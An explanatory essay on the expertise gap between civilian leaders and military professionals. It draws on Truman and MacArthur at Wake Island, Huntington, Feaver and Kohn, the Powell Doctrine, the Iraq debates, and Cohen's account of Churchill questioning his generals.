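# The expertise gap between civilian leaders and military professionals

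## What is the expertise gap, and why is it hard to oversee people who know more?

Civilian control of the military is the principle that elected politicians, and the officials they appoint, decide when and how a country uses its armed forces. Officers advise them and then carry out their decisions. This puts people who may never have served in the military in charge of people who have spent thirty years preparing for war. How that can work is a central question in the academic field of civil–military relations. Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* defines the field as the study of dealings among a state's public, government and armed forces.

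A meeting during the Korean War shows why it is hard to oversee people who know more. On 15 October 1950 President Harry Truman met General Douglas MacArthur, the commander of the United Nations forces in Korea, on Wake Island. MacArthur's troops had broken the North Korean invasion of the South and were driving north towards the Yalu River, the border with China. Truman asked him how likely Chinese or Soviet interference was. "Very little," MacArthur replied, according to *Substance of Statements Made at Wake Island Conference on 15 October 1950* (Bradley, 1950), which the country's most senior officer compiled from the Washington party's notes. MacArthur said China had 300,000 men in Manchuria, with perhaps 100,000 to 125,000 of them along the Yalu, and that only 50,000 or 60,000 could get across. He said they had no air force, and that if they made for Pyongyang "there would be the greatest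 slaughter". He also dismissed the Russians, and the next question, from one of Truman's advisers, was about war criminals.

Truman had commanded an artillery battery in the First World War, but that did not equip him to judge how many Chinese divisions could cross a river under air attack. Six weeks later, the answer had proved wrong, and a Chinese offensive threatened to destroy much of MacArthur's force. *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001) recounts that on 28 November MacArthur reported that he faced 200,000 Chinese troops and a new war.

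Rose, a CIA officer, shows that the CIA had reached much the same view as MacArthur three days before the meeting: full-scale Chinese intervention in 1950 was possible but "not probable" unless Moscow wanted a global war. *The Big Question*, a chapter of the U.S. Army's official history of the war, points out that nobody at the table challenged MacArthur and infers that he was voicing Washington's consensus. It is therefore too simple to say that a general misled the president. MacArthur later disputed the notes of the meeting, although he had not objected when the Pentagon sent him a copy that month. He said he had called his opinion speculative and the question a political one.

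### The three parts of the gap

The expertise gap is the difference in knowledge between those with authority to decide and the specialists who advise them and carry out their decisions. It has three parts, which MacArthur treated as one in his answer.

Technical knowledge means knowing what a force can do, such as how quickly a division moves, what damage aircraft can do to a column on a road, and how much fuel and ammunition an advance consumes. Officers learn this through training and command, and a civilian can pick up only some of it in office. Civilians also struggle to tell an honest estimate from one meant to sway a decision. *Risk Friction* (2017), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a recurring complaint from civilians in several administrations of both parties, who suspected officers of exaggerating troop requirements to make operations the officers disliked look too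 demanding. The suspicion may often be unfair, but a president who can't calculate the requirements has no direct way to find out.

Private information is knowledge of what is happening in the field, and it reaches civilians only after officers have collected and sifted it. According to the Army history, the day before the Wake Island meeting MacArthur's intelligence staff counted 24 Chinese divisions at crossing points along the Yalu. A full-strength Chinese division had about 10,000 men, so the count implied up to 240,000 troops, but MacArthur told Truman there were 100,000 to 125,000. The divisions may have been well under strength, but nobody asked whether they were. In late October, when the first Chinese prisoners described the intervention, the same staff marked their account "unconfirmed and thereby unaccepted".

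Historians still disagree about how much of this was honest error. Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu* includes the charge that MacArthur's intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, "doctored the intelligence" so that the advance could continue. The Army history gives a less sinister account, in which Willoughby filled his summaries with data about Chinese strength but never concluded that China would use it. A civilian in Washington would have found it hard to tell which had happened.

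Judgement, the third part, concerns what is worth risking. The officer has the advantage on the first two parts. *Civ-Mil Relations in the 21st Century* (2011), a post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, describes the standard problem for democracies as managing armed forces that understand the issues better and know more of the facts. That advantage doesn't carry over to judgement. Whether reaching the Yalu justified some chance of war with China depended on the defence of Europe, the views of allies and what the American public would bear. A career in the army doesn't make someone an authority on how to trade these against each other. Even Samuel Huntington, the political scientist who did most to argue for officers' independence, held that politics lay "beyond the scope of military competence" (quoted in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*).

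President Barack Obama's 2011 decision to withdraw troops from Afghanistan shows this division more clearly than Wake Island does. According to *President's Wrong Is His Right* (2011), a commentary on the website of the public radio station KUNC, Obama knew the military's view of the dangers and weighed them against other risks. The officers' role was to say that the plan was high-risk, and the president's was to accept that risk and impose it on them. Presidents can still misjudge risk, but officers' expertise does not give them a stronger claim than the president's to make the decision.

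In practice the parts are rarely separate. A general who calls a plan "too risky" is combining an estimate of what the enemy can do, a reading of reports from the front and a view about how much loss is acceptable. A civilian who defers to the general on the first two can also defer on the third without noticing. MacArthur's forecast had a similar flaw. He later explained that he had assumed American forces would retaliate against Chinese supply lines and bases. If those bases were in Manchuria, the decision to strike them belonged to Truman, so MacArthur's military forecast depended on a political choice that Truman had not made.

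### Why neither simple remedy works

Civilian leaders can respond to the gap by deferring to the specialists, accepting their recommendation without testing the reasoning behind it. This deference weakens accountability. The Air University primer describes how, in a democratic republic, the public delegates authority to the government, which delegates the use of force to the military. Voters can remove a president who blunders into a war, but if the president merely signs what a general proposes, the general is in effect making the decision, and voters can't remove the general.

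Deference also gives no instruction when officers disagree, as they often do. Feaver and Kohn (2021), in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, an article that the National Defense University assigns to senior officers, make this point with Abraham Lincoln, whose difficulty was to decide which generals to listen to. (Peter Feaver is a political scientist who served on the White House's national security staff under two presidents. Richard Kohn is a historian who once ran the Air Force's history programme.)

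The opposite remedy is for civilians to give orders and expect officers to make them work. Feaver and Kohn describe a civilian who wants to keep an aircraft carrier and its escorts off a hostile coast indefinitely to strengthen the hand of diplomats. Ships need maintenance, crews need relief, and a carrier kept in one place is missing from another, perhaps for months after the crisis ends, so the order is more demanding and harder to reverse than it sounds. A president who decides before hearing this may order something the navy cannot sustain, or can sustain only through sacrifices nobody has mentioned.

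### The right to be wrong

Feaver and Kohn argue that civilian leaders should have the last word even when officers know more, because the Constitution and the law give them the authority and the electorate chooses and dismisses them. That authority does not depend on civilians being wiser, and it includes "a right to be wrong" when they choose badly.

The principle requires officers to give candid advice before a decision, even when the president does not want it, and to carry out any legal order afterwards, however unwise they think it. Feaver and Kohn argue that the duty to disobey illegal orders does not extend to immoral ones, though they say several chairmen of the Joint Chiefs have voiced that belief. Military law makes no exception for immoral orders, they argue, and personal moral standards vary too much to serve as a test. They also oppose resignation in protest, because a threat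 to resign would let a general impose a preference on an elected leader, and presidents would start to pick senior officers who are compliant. Officers do have one lawful outlet for disagreement, since Congress can require them to give their personal opinion of a policy under oath.

Feaver and Kohn hold that civilians' right to be wrong includes a right to hear workable options that fit the president's goals. In their view, officers should offer these options even if they think the idea is bad, if only to show the president how hard it would be.

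An obvious objection to civilian leaders' right to be wrong is that soldiers die in badly chosen wars, and an officer who foresees the failure has to help bring it about. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) looks back over thirty years of American experience and calls this right the principal norm for democracies, while acknowledging that it strains military professionalism. The defence has to be that the alternative is worse, because a military that obeys only when it agrees is no longer under anyone's control. That seems right, but it is an argument about who decides, and it doesn't help a president decide well or know when to trust the experts.

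### Who advises and who commands in the United States

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from the United States, where several bodies stand between a president and a battlefield.

| Body | Who they are | Part in a decision |
|---|---|---|
| President | Elected civilian and commander in chief | Decides, and may give orders to the forces |
| Secretary of defense | Civilian whom the president appoints | Runs the Pentagon; the only other civilian who may give the forces orders |
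| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Mainly civilian staff | Helps the secretary to direct the Pentagon and examine its plans |
| National Security Council staff | White House staff, including some serving officers | Prepares the president's decisions on defence and foreign policy |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Heads of the armed services and their chairman | Advise the president and the secretary |
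| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The most senior serving officer | Principal military adviser; commands no forces |
| Field commanders | Generals and admirals in charge of a region or a war | Plan and run operations |

The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the principal military adviser, a role the chiefs had previously held as a group. It also confirmed that orders run from the president through the secretary of defense to the field commanders, and that the Joint Chiefs are outside this chain of command.

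The two civilian staffs cause much of the friction. They cannot give orders, but a president or secretary has little time to examine a war plan and relies on them to do it. Officers often resent their questions. Feaver and Kohn sum up this attitude as "I believe in civilian control, but you are the wrong civilian." Feaver and Kohn consider the questions proper when the president or the secretary has asked the staff to oversee military affairs. Feaver was once one of those civilians, which may influence this judgment, but the logic is hard to fault because a president who can't send anyone to ask questions can oversee very little.

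### Mismatched expectations

American civilians have never faced a serious attempt at a military coup, yet Feaver and Kohn observe that almost every secretary of defense since the 1940s has arrived believing that the military had gained too much influence under the previous secretary. They trace this persistent unease to officers and civilians having different ideas of their jobs. Officers learn in their professional schools that civilians set policy and the military decides how to fight. Civilians, most of whom have given the matter little thought, act as though the division weren't fixed and adjust it to suit the politics and stakes of the moment. Officers therefore regard some of what civilians consider ordinary supervision as meddling.

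Civilians and officers also want decisions at different times. Civilians, especially those closest to the president, try to keep several options open for as long as possible because circumstances change and a president may need to back out. Officers want one clear decision early because troops and supplies take time to move and a plan improves with preparation. As a result, civilians suspect deliberate stalling when the military is slow to offer alternatives. When civilians will not state a firm objective, officers suspect a delay that could get people killed.

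Both sides have a reasonable case, and the expertise gap makes their dispute harder to settle. An officer who says the president must choose by Friday is making a technical claim about ships and railways that may be true, but the deadline also leaves less time for questions. Feaver and Kohn recommend repeated, candid discussion in which civilians keep the final say, which is close to what the historian Eliot Cohen calls the unequal dialogue. They add that the two sides must build trust before a crisis because they can't build it during one.

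### Two answers to one question

*The Right to Be Right* (Feaver, 2011) divides scholars into two camps on how far civilians should defer to the military on decisions during a war. Professional supremacists think the main danger is that civilians will ignore or micromanage the military, so they want officers to have an adequate voice and room to do their work. Civilian supremacists are more worried about weak civilian direction, and want well-informed civilians to guide the key decisions and overrule officers when necessary.

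Both camps can accept that civilians have a right to be wrong. They disagree about how often civilians should use it, and the answer depends largely on which kind of mistake has done more damage. The Wake Island meeting fits neither position well. MacArthur had a full hearing and no interference, as a professional supremacist would want, and his forecast was badly wrong. A civilian supremacist would say that Truman should have pressed him on the numbers. Perhaps he should have, but if Truman had checked the forecast with the CIA when he got home, it would have told him much the same thing.

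## Why leave military operations to the professionals?

Professional supremacists owe much of their case to Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), which treats officership as a profession like medicine or law. Huntington wrote that "the peculiar skill of the officer is the management of violence". He meant planning and directing large forces, which takes decades of schooling and command to learn. According to *Wider Officer Competence* (Roennfeldt, 2019), the phrase still shapes how the American officer corps sees its own competence. The British general John Hackett likewise described soldiering in *Profession of Arms* (1962) as a profession with its own technical knowledge, doctrine, education and career structure. *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession* (Huntington, 1963) added that technology had made the work harder and more complex since 1945.

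Huntington also thought officers would obey more reliably if civilians respected this expertise. Under the arrangement he called objective control, officers get autonomy in military affairs, and in return they stay out of politics and serve whoever legitimately holds power. The reasoning appears to be that officers who can count on running their own sphere don't need the political allies they would soon look for if politicians kept reversing their professional decisions. According to Classics of Strategy's *The Soldier and the State*, Huntington limited this autonomy to operations and tactics, and left policy and grand strategy to civilians.

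Eliot Cohen later called this the normal theory, but few people thought it normal in 1957. The political scientist Risa Brooks writes in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020) that Huntington's book caused enormous controversy, partly because it praised Prussia's civil–military relations. Officers now learn his division of labour in their professional schools, and some seem to have absorbed a stronger version than he wrote. An essay in *Small Wars Journal* complains that army officers think they should have complete independence "once the shooting happens".

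### Four practical arguments

Besides Huntington's theory of professions, one argument for deference is that battlefield information goes out of date quickly. A battalion commander can see that a bridge is down or that a village has emptied overnight, but much of this is stale by the time it has passed through several headquarters to Washington. Armies deal with the problem through mission command, in which a senior officer states the aim and leaves a junior one to choose the means. (War on the Rocks describes writers who stretch the idea into a duty to disobey specific orders for the sake of the larger mission.) The delay is a good reason to trust the battalion commander, but a weaker reason to trust the generals whom presidents talk to. MacArthur, for example, ran the Korean War from Tokyo and also relied on reports that other people had sifted.

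Civilian interference also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a failure. If a general plans a campaign and loses it, the president knows whom to dismiss. If the secretary of defense has cut the force and changed the timetable, the general can blame the cuts, the secretary can blame the execution, and neither claim is easy to disprove. In *The Inheritance* (2022), Mara Karlin, a scholar with long experience in the Pentagon, describes hearing cadets at a service academy list the officials they blamed for the Iraq War. They named Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, and two of his civilian subordinates, but no generals. Most of the cadets had been in kindergarten when the war began, so they had picked up this view from older officers. Keeping civilians out would make it easier to hold the general responsible for the campaign, but it would also give the president, whom voters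 hold responsible for the whole war, less influence over how it goes.

Amateurs may also overrate their grasp of detail. A secretary who strikes one unit from a deployment schedule may not know that the units behind it were relying on its trucks. People who have mastered part of a subject are especially prone to this because they have little sense of what they are missing. According to Classics of Strategy's *Civil-Military Relations*, even Cohen accepts that a politician who tries to dictate military action is almost always being foolish, though he would keep every part of the field open to civilian oversight. Many veterans go much further. Karlin cites a 2020 survey in which nearly 70 per cent of those who had served since the attacks of September 2001 agreed that civilians who have not been to war should not question those who have. Most recent presidents have not been to war, so that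 rule would apply to them too.

The last argument is that experts who expect to be overruled may stop saying what they think. In The American Prospect's *Uncivil Military Relations*, the historian Andrew Bacevich, a retired army officer, argues that Rumsfeld treated professional advice with disdain and in effect silenced the most senior generals. Bacevich allows that Rumsfeld had some reason to suspect that other considerations had tainted the advice. His complaint is serious, but it supports hearing officers out rather than deferring to them. Officers will probably keep speaking frankly to a civilian who listens and gives reasons, even if that civilian sometimes decides against them.

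*Principals with Agency* (2022) observes that few scholars think civilians should never defer to military professionals, because governments keep professional forces for their expertise.

### How Vietnam became a lesson about meddling

Many American officers came out of the Vietnam War believing that civilians had stopped them from winning it. Karlin describes a version of this belief in which the United States would have won with the right strategy if civilian strategists had let the military fight the kind of war it knew best. James Webb, a former Marine who later became a senator, accused civilian leaders of micromanagement and poor decisions, and thought senior officers should have denounced them. In *The Soldier, the Statesman, and the Military Historian*, Russell Weigley (1999) describes a determination that the tradition of civilian control would "never again" bind officers into a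 war they thought they could not win.

This lesson calls for caution because an army that has lost a war has a motive to blame someone else. Karlin compares it with the belief among German veterans of the First World War that politicians had stabbed them in the back, and she cites the scholar Jeffrey Kimball's view that such legends commonly follow defeat. The comparison does not settle whether civilians really ignored the Joint Chiefs over Vietnam.

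In November 1984 Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's secretary of defense, set out six tests for sending troops into combat. A vital interest had to be at stake. The government had to commit enough force to win, define its political and military objectives, and keep checking that the forces matched them. It needed reasonable assurance that Congress and the public would support the operation, and it could send troops only as a last resort.

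Colin Powell, who was Weinberger's military assistant at the time, had served two tours in Vietnam. As chairman of the Joint Chiefs from 1989, he pressed similar ideas, which became known as the Powell Doctrine. It called for settling on a clear political objective, sticking to it and using all the force necessary. "Decisive force ends wars quickly and in the long run saves lives," he wrote. Powell later denied that the doctrine consisted of rules, although he had once used that word himself. An officer who was a West Point cadet in the later 1990s recalled in print that the doctrine was "essentially gospel" there.

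These criteria fit awkwardly with Huntington's division of labour. He left the decision to go to war to civilians, and it is a political question whether a war serves a vital interest or will have public support. Weinberger, as a civilian, could properly set such conditions, but when the chairman of the Joint Chiefs sets them, his advice about how to fight starts to limit when a president may fight. During discussions about Bosnia, Powell said that when civilians call an operation limited, "it means they do not care whether you achieve a result or not". Karlin objects that this approach offers a president only a massive war or nothing, and rules out gradual pressure on an enemy. Frank Hoffman, a sceptic whom she quotes, still finds the criteria useful because they raise questions of purpose, risk and cost before the fighting starts.

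### The Gulf War of 1991

The 1991 Gulf War seemed to prove the officers right. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the United States sent half a million troops, bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks and then drove them out in a ground campaign of about a hundred hours. Powell said he had been able to guarantee the outcome because "the president gave us everything we asked for". Officers saw the war as the reverse of Vietnam because it had a clear aim, overwhelming force and public support.

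Civilians intervened in planning the Gulf War more than this account suggests. In October 1990 the staff of General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander in the Gulf, showed the White House a ground plan that would have sent a single army corps towards the main Iraqi defences. Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, rejected it and had a team in the Pentagon study an attack through the desert to the west. Schwarzkopf was also unhappy with the original plan, and his staff had warned that a better one would need more troops. The eventual plan used two army corps and swung them around the Iraqi flank. Officers and civilians can both claim some credit for it.

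The hunt for Scud missiles was a more direct intrusion. When Iraq began firing Scuds at Israel in January 1991, Schwarzkopf thought them militarily insignificant. Cheney and the White House feared that Israel would retaliate and Arab governments would then leave the coalition, so they pressed for aircraft, and later special forces, to search western Iraq for the launchers. The searchers may not have destroyed a single mobile launcher. Israel stayed out of the war, though the hunt was only one of several efforts to keep it out. Schwarzkopf's judgment of the Scuds as weapons was sound, but it left out the danger to the coalition that concerned the civilians.

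Even President Bush's generosity with troops looks less like deference in light of the advice he received. Karlin reports that Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, believed Powell had deliberately asked for so many troops in the hope that Bush would refuse and call off the operation. Powell may well have wanted the troops for the reasons he gave, but Scowcroft advised Bush to grant the whole request because he thought nothing else would win the military's support.

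Weigley argues that at the end of the 1991 Gulf War, Powell went beyond a chairman's customary role by pre-empting decisions that might have prolonged the war and that belonged to the president and other civilians. The war shows that civilians can choose a limited aim and leave most of the daily fighting to a commander, but it is poor evidence that officers win when politicians leave them alone.

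### Desch's case and the replies

In 2007, with the war in Iraq going badly, the political scientist Michael Desch argued in *Bush and the Generals* that civilians had caused much of the trouble by abandoning the old division of labour with the military. In the article, quoted at length in the Burkean Reflections blog post *Civil-Military Relations in the Bush Administration* (2007), Desch argued that George W. Bush's administration arrived determined to reassert civilian control, and that its officials overruled officers on how many troops to send to Iraq and when. He added that Cohen's book *Supreme Command*, which praises wartime leaders who challenged their generals, had circulated widely among those officials.

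Desch thought officers should decide the size of the force. "It was a debate about operational issues," he says in The Christian Science Monitor's *At Pentagon, a delicate civilian-military balance*. He wanted to return to Huntington's separate spheres, which he thought would produce better policy and better relations. He could point to the Iraq Study Group, a bipartisan panel that in December 2006 urged the next secretary of defense to make senior officers feel free to give independent advice. The panel's proposal supports his complaint about candour more than it supports a return to separate spheres, since a president can hear independent advice and still reject it.

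*Foreign Affairs* printed several replies to Desch together in *Salute and Disobey* (Myers, Kohn and colleagues, 2007). Richard Myers, who chaired the Joint Chiefs during the invasion, and Richard Kohn accused Desch of important errors of fact and interpretation. They also rejected his claim that the 1999 intervention in Kosovo was a sign of poor civil–military relations. Myers, unlike Kohn, had his own record to defend. Lawrence Korb, a former Pentagon official, discussed the administration's use of officers to support its political agenda, a problem that more autonomy in operations would not obviously solve.

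Mackubin Owens agrees that there was a troubling division between officers and civilians but does not put most of the blame on Bush. Burkean Reflections' *Rumsfeld Revisited* (2007) reproduces a passage in which he argues that Rumsfeld's uniformed critics had not foreseen the insurgency either. He blames the Weinberger and Powell criteria for part of the failure, because generals looking for an exit strategy aren't thinking about how to turn a military success into a political one. He also shares the old civilian suspicion that the military inflates its troop estimates, and he cites the Balkans in the 1990s as a reason for Rumsfeld to doubt the army's next large figure.

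*Dereliction of Duty Redux* (2007), a critique from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, accepts Desch's claim that the Joint Chiefs would have sent more troops if left to themselves, but doubts that they would have planned the occupation any better. That seems the fairest reading of his evidence. Officers may have had the better estimate of troop numbers, but a general rule of deference requires evidence that they would have run the whole enterprise well, and a better estimate doesn't establish that.

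### What the case assumes

Desch's argument works only if someone can say which questions are operational. Troop numbers, which sound operational, also affect how long a president has for diplomacy and whether the army can govern a city after taking it. Owens points out that a larger force would have taken longer to assemble and might have denied the United States the chance of surprise. Even a Hoover Institution essay that calls for a stronger military voice after Iraq says there are usually no clear lines between strategy and operations, because the way a war will be fought affects whether it is worth fighting.

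Officers who believe in the division can also define their own job too narrowly. Brooks cites General Stanley McChrystal, who pushed for more troops for Afghanistan in 2009. Ten years later he reflected that he might have avoided controversy by managing with fewer, but that as a "technician" he had needed them for his operational objectives. On this view, it was for someone else to decide whether those objectives were worth the troops. According to a later assessment in Contemporary Thinkers' *Samuel Huntington*, many of Huntington's concepts are still useful, but objective control is weakest on how political leaders and the most senior officers, whose spheres overlap, should deal with each other.

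The case for deference also assumes that military professionals agree with one another. Huntington's account of professionalism took one side in an old dispute among American officers. Brooks traces his view to Emory Upton, who wanted a standing professional army with authority over operations. Upton's opponents followed John McAuley Palmer, who thought that a professional monopoly on command broke with American tradition. Officers also disagree about particular wars. Bush, like Lincoln, received conflicting advice. Feaver and Kohn recall that in 2006 some distinguished officers advised him to send more troops to Iraq and others advised against it.

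## Why should civilians question operational decisions?

Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) answers the case for deference with a study of four civilian leaders who won wars while constantly interfering in how their generals fought them. Cohen, then a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University and a member of a board that advised the secretary of defense, disputes what he calls the normal theory, Huntington's division of labour between civilians and officers. Under this theory, civilians should not ask many questions about tactics, equipment, campaign design or measures of success, or press for the dismissal of any but the most senior officers (Cohen, quoted in a review by the naval officer Jan van Tol, 2003). Cohen claims that the great war leaders won because they asked such questions and pressed for such dismissals.

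### Why staying out is also a choice

Cohen starts from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's view that war is a continuation of politics. If so, even a small military detail can have political consequences. Cohen's example is a wartime decision about whether to raise the speed of Atlantic convoys by two knots. A faster convoy was safer for the ships in it, but it left slower ships to cross at greater risk. The navy could estimate the losses either way, but it was up to Winston Churchill's government to decide how much risk Britain should take with its supplies.

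Officers also disagree among themselves. Cohen described to PBS NewsHour a dispute over "Window", the British code name for material that bombers could drop to confuse German radar. The officers who ran the bomber force wanted to use it to reduce their losses. Those who defended Britain feared that the Germans would copy it in raids on British cities. The Royal Air Force could not agree, so Churchill had to settle the question. Donald Connelly (2010), in *The Unequal Professional Dialogue*, a paper for the U.S. Army's staff college, finds that American disputes usually set one group of civilians and officers against another. For instance, Generals Omar Bradley and George Marshall backed Truman against MacArthur, while Republicans in Congress backed MacArthur.

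Huntington compared officers with doctors and lawyers, but Cohen thinks the comparison fails at the top of the profession. A surgeon operates every week, while a general may reach high command without ever having directed a large force in war, and is then as much a "novice in making the great decisions of war" as the politician. Experience of an earlier war may also not fit the present one. Connelly argues that Matthew Ridgway, who had led airborne infantry in the Second World War, was better prepared to fight the Chinese in Korea in 1951 than his predecessor Walton Walker, who had led armoured forces. A president has to judge whether a particular general suits a particular war, and has few ways to do so except by talking to that general in detail.

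A president who stays out of operations is therefore still making choices. By approving a plan unread, the president accepts its risks, sides with the officers who wrote it and assumes that their experience fits the war, without knowing what the alternatives were. This part of Cohen's case is hard to rebut because it doesn't depend on the president being good at strategy. But it does not show that presidents who ask questions get better results.

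### Probing without dictating

Cohen's alternative is the unequal dialogue, a blunt argument that goes on throughout a war. Civilians keep the final say, but officers are supposed to be just as frank. Cohen recounts that when the head of the Royal Air Force apologised for yelling at Churchill, Churchill replied that in war "you don't have to be nice, you just have to be right".

Cohen wants civilians to question war plans without taking over the general's job. For example, a civilian can ask why a division is where it is instead of ordering the general to move it. The general can then give a good answer and keep the plan. Cohen (2016), in *Military Commanders Part 2*, says that Churchill's advisers usually revised their views when they had no plausible answer to his questions, and that Churchill revised his when they did.

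In practice, questioning can become pressure, as it does when a prime minister asks the same question five times. Cohen told a Harvard audience that the dialogue is "not about bullying or intimidation" (The Harvard Crimson, 2002). Yet Patrick Garrity, in his admiring review *It is Always Right to Probe* (2002), says that Cohen's four leaders might "coax or bully", though he adds that all of them tolerated and even promoted men who disagreed with them. How a leader treats officers who keep disagreeing is probably a better test of bullying than the leader's tone.

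Abraham Lincoln had almost no military background. He had served for about a month in a campaign against Native Americans and had seen no combat. As president he wrote probing letters to his generals, but his most important intervention was putting Ulysses S. Grant in charge of the Union armies early in 1864, after a series of disappointing commanders. He chose Grant because Grant's idea of the war matched his own.

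When Georges Clemenceau became premier of France in November 1917, his two leading generals disagreed. Ferdinand Foch leaned towards attack and Philippe Pétain towards defence. Both were able, so Clemenceau had to arbitrate between them. He also visited the front often, to the dismay of the high command, and reviewed the choice of generals down to division commanders.

David Ben-Gurion led Israel in the war of 1948 with forces that had developed as an insurgency. He made their commanders turn them into a conventional army during the fighting. Ben-Gurion thought that expert advice was vital but that technical experts should not make the decisions. His reorganisation looks more like an order than a question, which suggests that the leaders Cohen describes sometimes went beyond questioning their commanders.

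### Churchill and the invasion exercise

In early 1941 Britain expected a German invasion that spring. From 22 to 25 January General Alan Brooke, who commanded the forces defending the country, held an exercise called VICTOR. The staff assumed that five German divisions, two of them armoured, had landed on the Norfolk coast against heavy opposition and were all in action within 48 hours.

On 30 March Churchill sent a note about the exercise to General Hastings Ismay, his chief military assistant. He presumed that the staff had worked out the details of "this remarkable feat", and he asked to see them. He wanted to know how many ships had carried the five divisions, and how many armoured vehicles, lorries, guns and tons of stores they had brought. He asked how many men and vehicles had landed in the first 12 hours, and what losses the staff had assigned to them. He also asked where the transports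 were during two days of fighting and what warships were escorting them, and whether German fighters had controlled the air over the beaches in daylight and how many that had taken.

Churchill then asked the same officers to plan a British landing on the French coast with an identical force, assuming German naval superiority in the Channel and the same distance from fighter cover. Any officer who called such a landing impossible would have to explain why the German one had succeeded.

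Brooke replied on 7 April that the staff had assumed the Germans would lose 10 per cent of their force in the crossing and 5 to 10 per cent in landing, and would use petrol and food they found in Britain. A few weeks later Churchill wrote back that British landings in Greece had proved much more difficult than the staff had assumed. He had also noticed that, for the last two days of the exercise, the staff credited the Germans with 1,500 fighter sorties and the British with only 432, although the Germans had farther to fly. He asked how much warning of the invasion the staff had assumed, and why they expected the Germans to capture so much petrol. Cohen reports that Churchill never got an answer about the petrol. Brooke kept replying to his other points until the correspondence petered out in mid-May.

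The exchange exposed several assumptions that favoured the enemy. These were reasonable in an exercise, as Churchill acknowledged, because a commander training defenders wants a hard test. He objected to using them as a serious estimate of what Germany could do. The risk was real, because the army was already applying lessons from VICTOR to actual deployments. The Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Reinforcement of British Troops in Northern Ireland* draws on the exercise to warn against waiting until fighting had begun before sending reinforcements there. That lesson was probably sound whatever the Germans could land in Norfolk, because the division assigned to reinforce Ulster needed at least 11 days to get ashore.

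A larger decision also depended on the threat of invasion. Stephen Coulson's *Static and Dynamic Strategy Making* describes the dilemma of dividing British forces in 1941 between home defence, the Mediterranean and Australasia. Churchill disagreed about the priorities with Sir John Dill, the head of the army, and later with Brooke. That spring Churchill wanted to send tanks to the Middle East, but Dill and other advisers thought the danger at home was too great. The convoy carrying the tanks, code-named TIGER, lost one ship to a mine and delivered about 250 tanks.

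Cohen treats this as a success for Churchill's questioning, but the convoy's safe arrival shows only that the ships could get through. Whether Britain could spare the tanks depended on whether Germany would invade, and in June Germany attacked the Soviet Union instead. The questions didn't settle the matter in advance either, because on 14 May, at about the time the correspondence with Brooke ended, Churchill was already asking how the unloading was going. The questioning was useful because it gave him good reason to discount one gloomy estimate while he decided how much risk to take, but it didn't prove him right. Brooke did not suffer for arguing back, and by December Churchill had made him head of the army.

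### Questions a non-expert can ask

Churchill could ask all his questions about VICTOR without knowing how to land a division. He asked similar questions in other minutes from 1941, which he printed in his war memoir *The Grand Alliance*, available on Faded Page.

| What to ask about | Churchill's version in 1941 | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Why would the Germans capture large stocks of petrol? | A condition the plan needs and nobody has justified |
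| Evidence | What guns did we find in the captured Italian ports, and what had intelligence estimated? | Whether the people making the estimates have been reliable |
| The enemy's reply | What happened to the transports during two days of fighting? | Whether the planners let the other side fight back |
| Signs of failure | How many U-boats do we sink each month, and how many is Germany adding? | Whether the present method is working |

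On 8 May Churchill asked for a list of the defences British forces had found in Italian ports in Africa, so he could compare it with the earlier intelligence estimates. He added that the intelligence staff "must not realise" he was making the comparison. By 26 May he had concluded that the estimates were "very much exaggerated". A civilian who can't judge a forecast when officers make it can still record how accurate earlier forecasts were.

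In November 1941 Churchill questioned the methods Britain was already using against U-boats. He told the navy's leaders that Britain was sinking fewer than two U-boats a month while Germany's fleet was growing by nearly twenty. On those figures the existing methods could not succeed, so he called a special meeting. Comparing the figures took only subtraction, but someone had to collect them and be willing to show them to him.

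Asking MacArthur about his assumptions might have helped Truman at Wake Island. Truman could have asked which bases MacArthur expected American aircraft to bomb if China entered the Korean War, even without his own count of Chinese divisions.

### The cases that Cohen left out

Cohen's four leaders questioned their commanders and won. He also discusses Vietnam, where in his view Lyndon Johnson's government failed to test the army's strategy and lost. His comparison leaves out leaders who questioned their commanders and lost, and leaders who deferred to them and won. Without such cases, it is hard to tell whether questioning helps to win wars or is simply what forceful leaders do, whether or not they win.

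Adolf Hitler is the obvious example of a leader who immersed himself in military detail and lost. He took personal command of the German army in December 1941 and repeatedly overruled his generals on operations. A defender of Cohen can say that Hitler dictated to his generals, whereas Churchill questioned his. That distinction is fair, but it becomes circular if people apply it only after they know who lost. It should rest on signs that an observer could check during the war, such as whether the leader gives way to a good answer and whether officers who argue keep their jobs. Hitler dismissed generals who resisted him, while Churchill promoted Brooke, who argued with him.

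Churchill's own failures are a harder problem for Cohen because skill in finding weak points in other people's plans evidently did not protect Churchill from weak points in his own. *The Pentagon's House Philosopher*, a hostile review in The Globalist (2002), points out that he moved troops from the North African desert to Greece in early 1941, which weakened the British just as Erwin Rommel's German force was arriving in Libya. The expedition to Greece overlapped with the correspondence about VICTOR. Later that year he sent the *Prince of Wales* and the *Repulse* to the Far East without effective air cover, and the Japanese sank both.

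Cohen concedes that Churchill's record on operations was mixed, but argues that Churchill let others talk him out of his mistakes. The Globalist's reviewer replies that Franklin Roosevelt and the Allied chiefs in Washington overruled Churchill, who could not browbeat them as he could his own staff. John Plimpton, reviewing Cohen's book for Churchill enthusiasts, cites Ismay's view that Churchill did accept military advice on critical matters, including advice against attacking northern Norway. Each account may be right about different episodes. But if The Globalist's reviewer is partly right, civilian questioning of operational decisions also requires people strong enough to stop the civilian leader.

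The same reviewer names Woodrow Wilson and Roosevelt as leaders who won after choosing first-class commanders and giving them a free hand. Wilson fits that description better than Roosevelt, who is a poor example because he ordered the 1942 landings in North Africa against the advice of George Marshall, the head of the US Army. Deference can also fail. According to FindLaw's discussion of the book, James Madison left the daily conduct of the War of 1812 to his generals and admirals. The British burned Washington in 1814.

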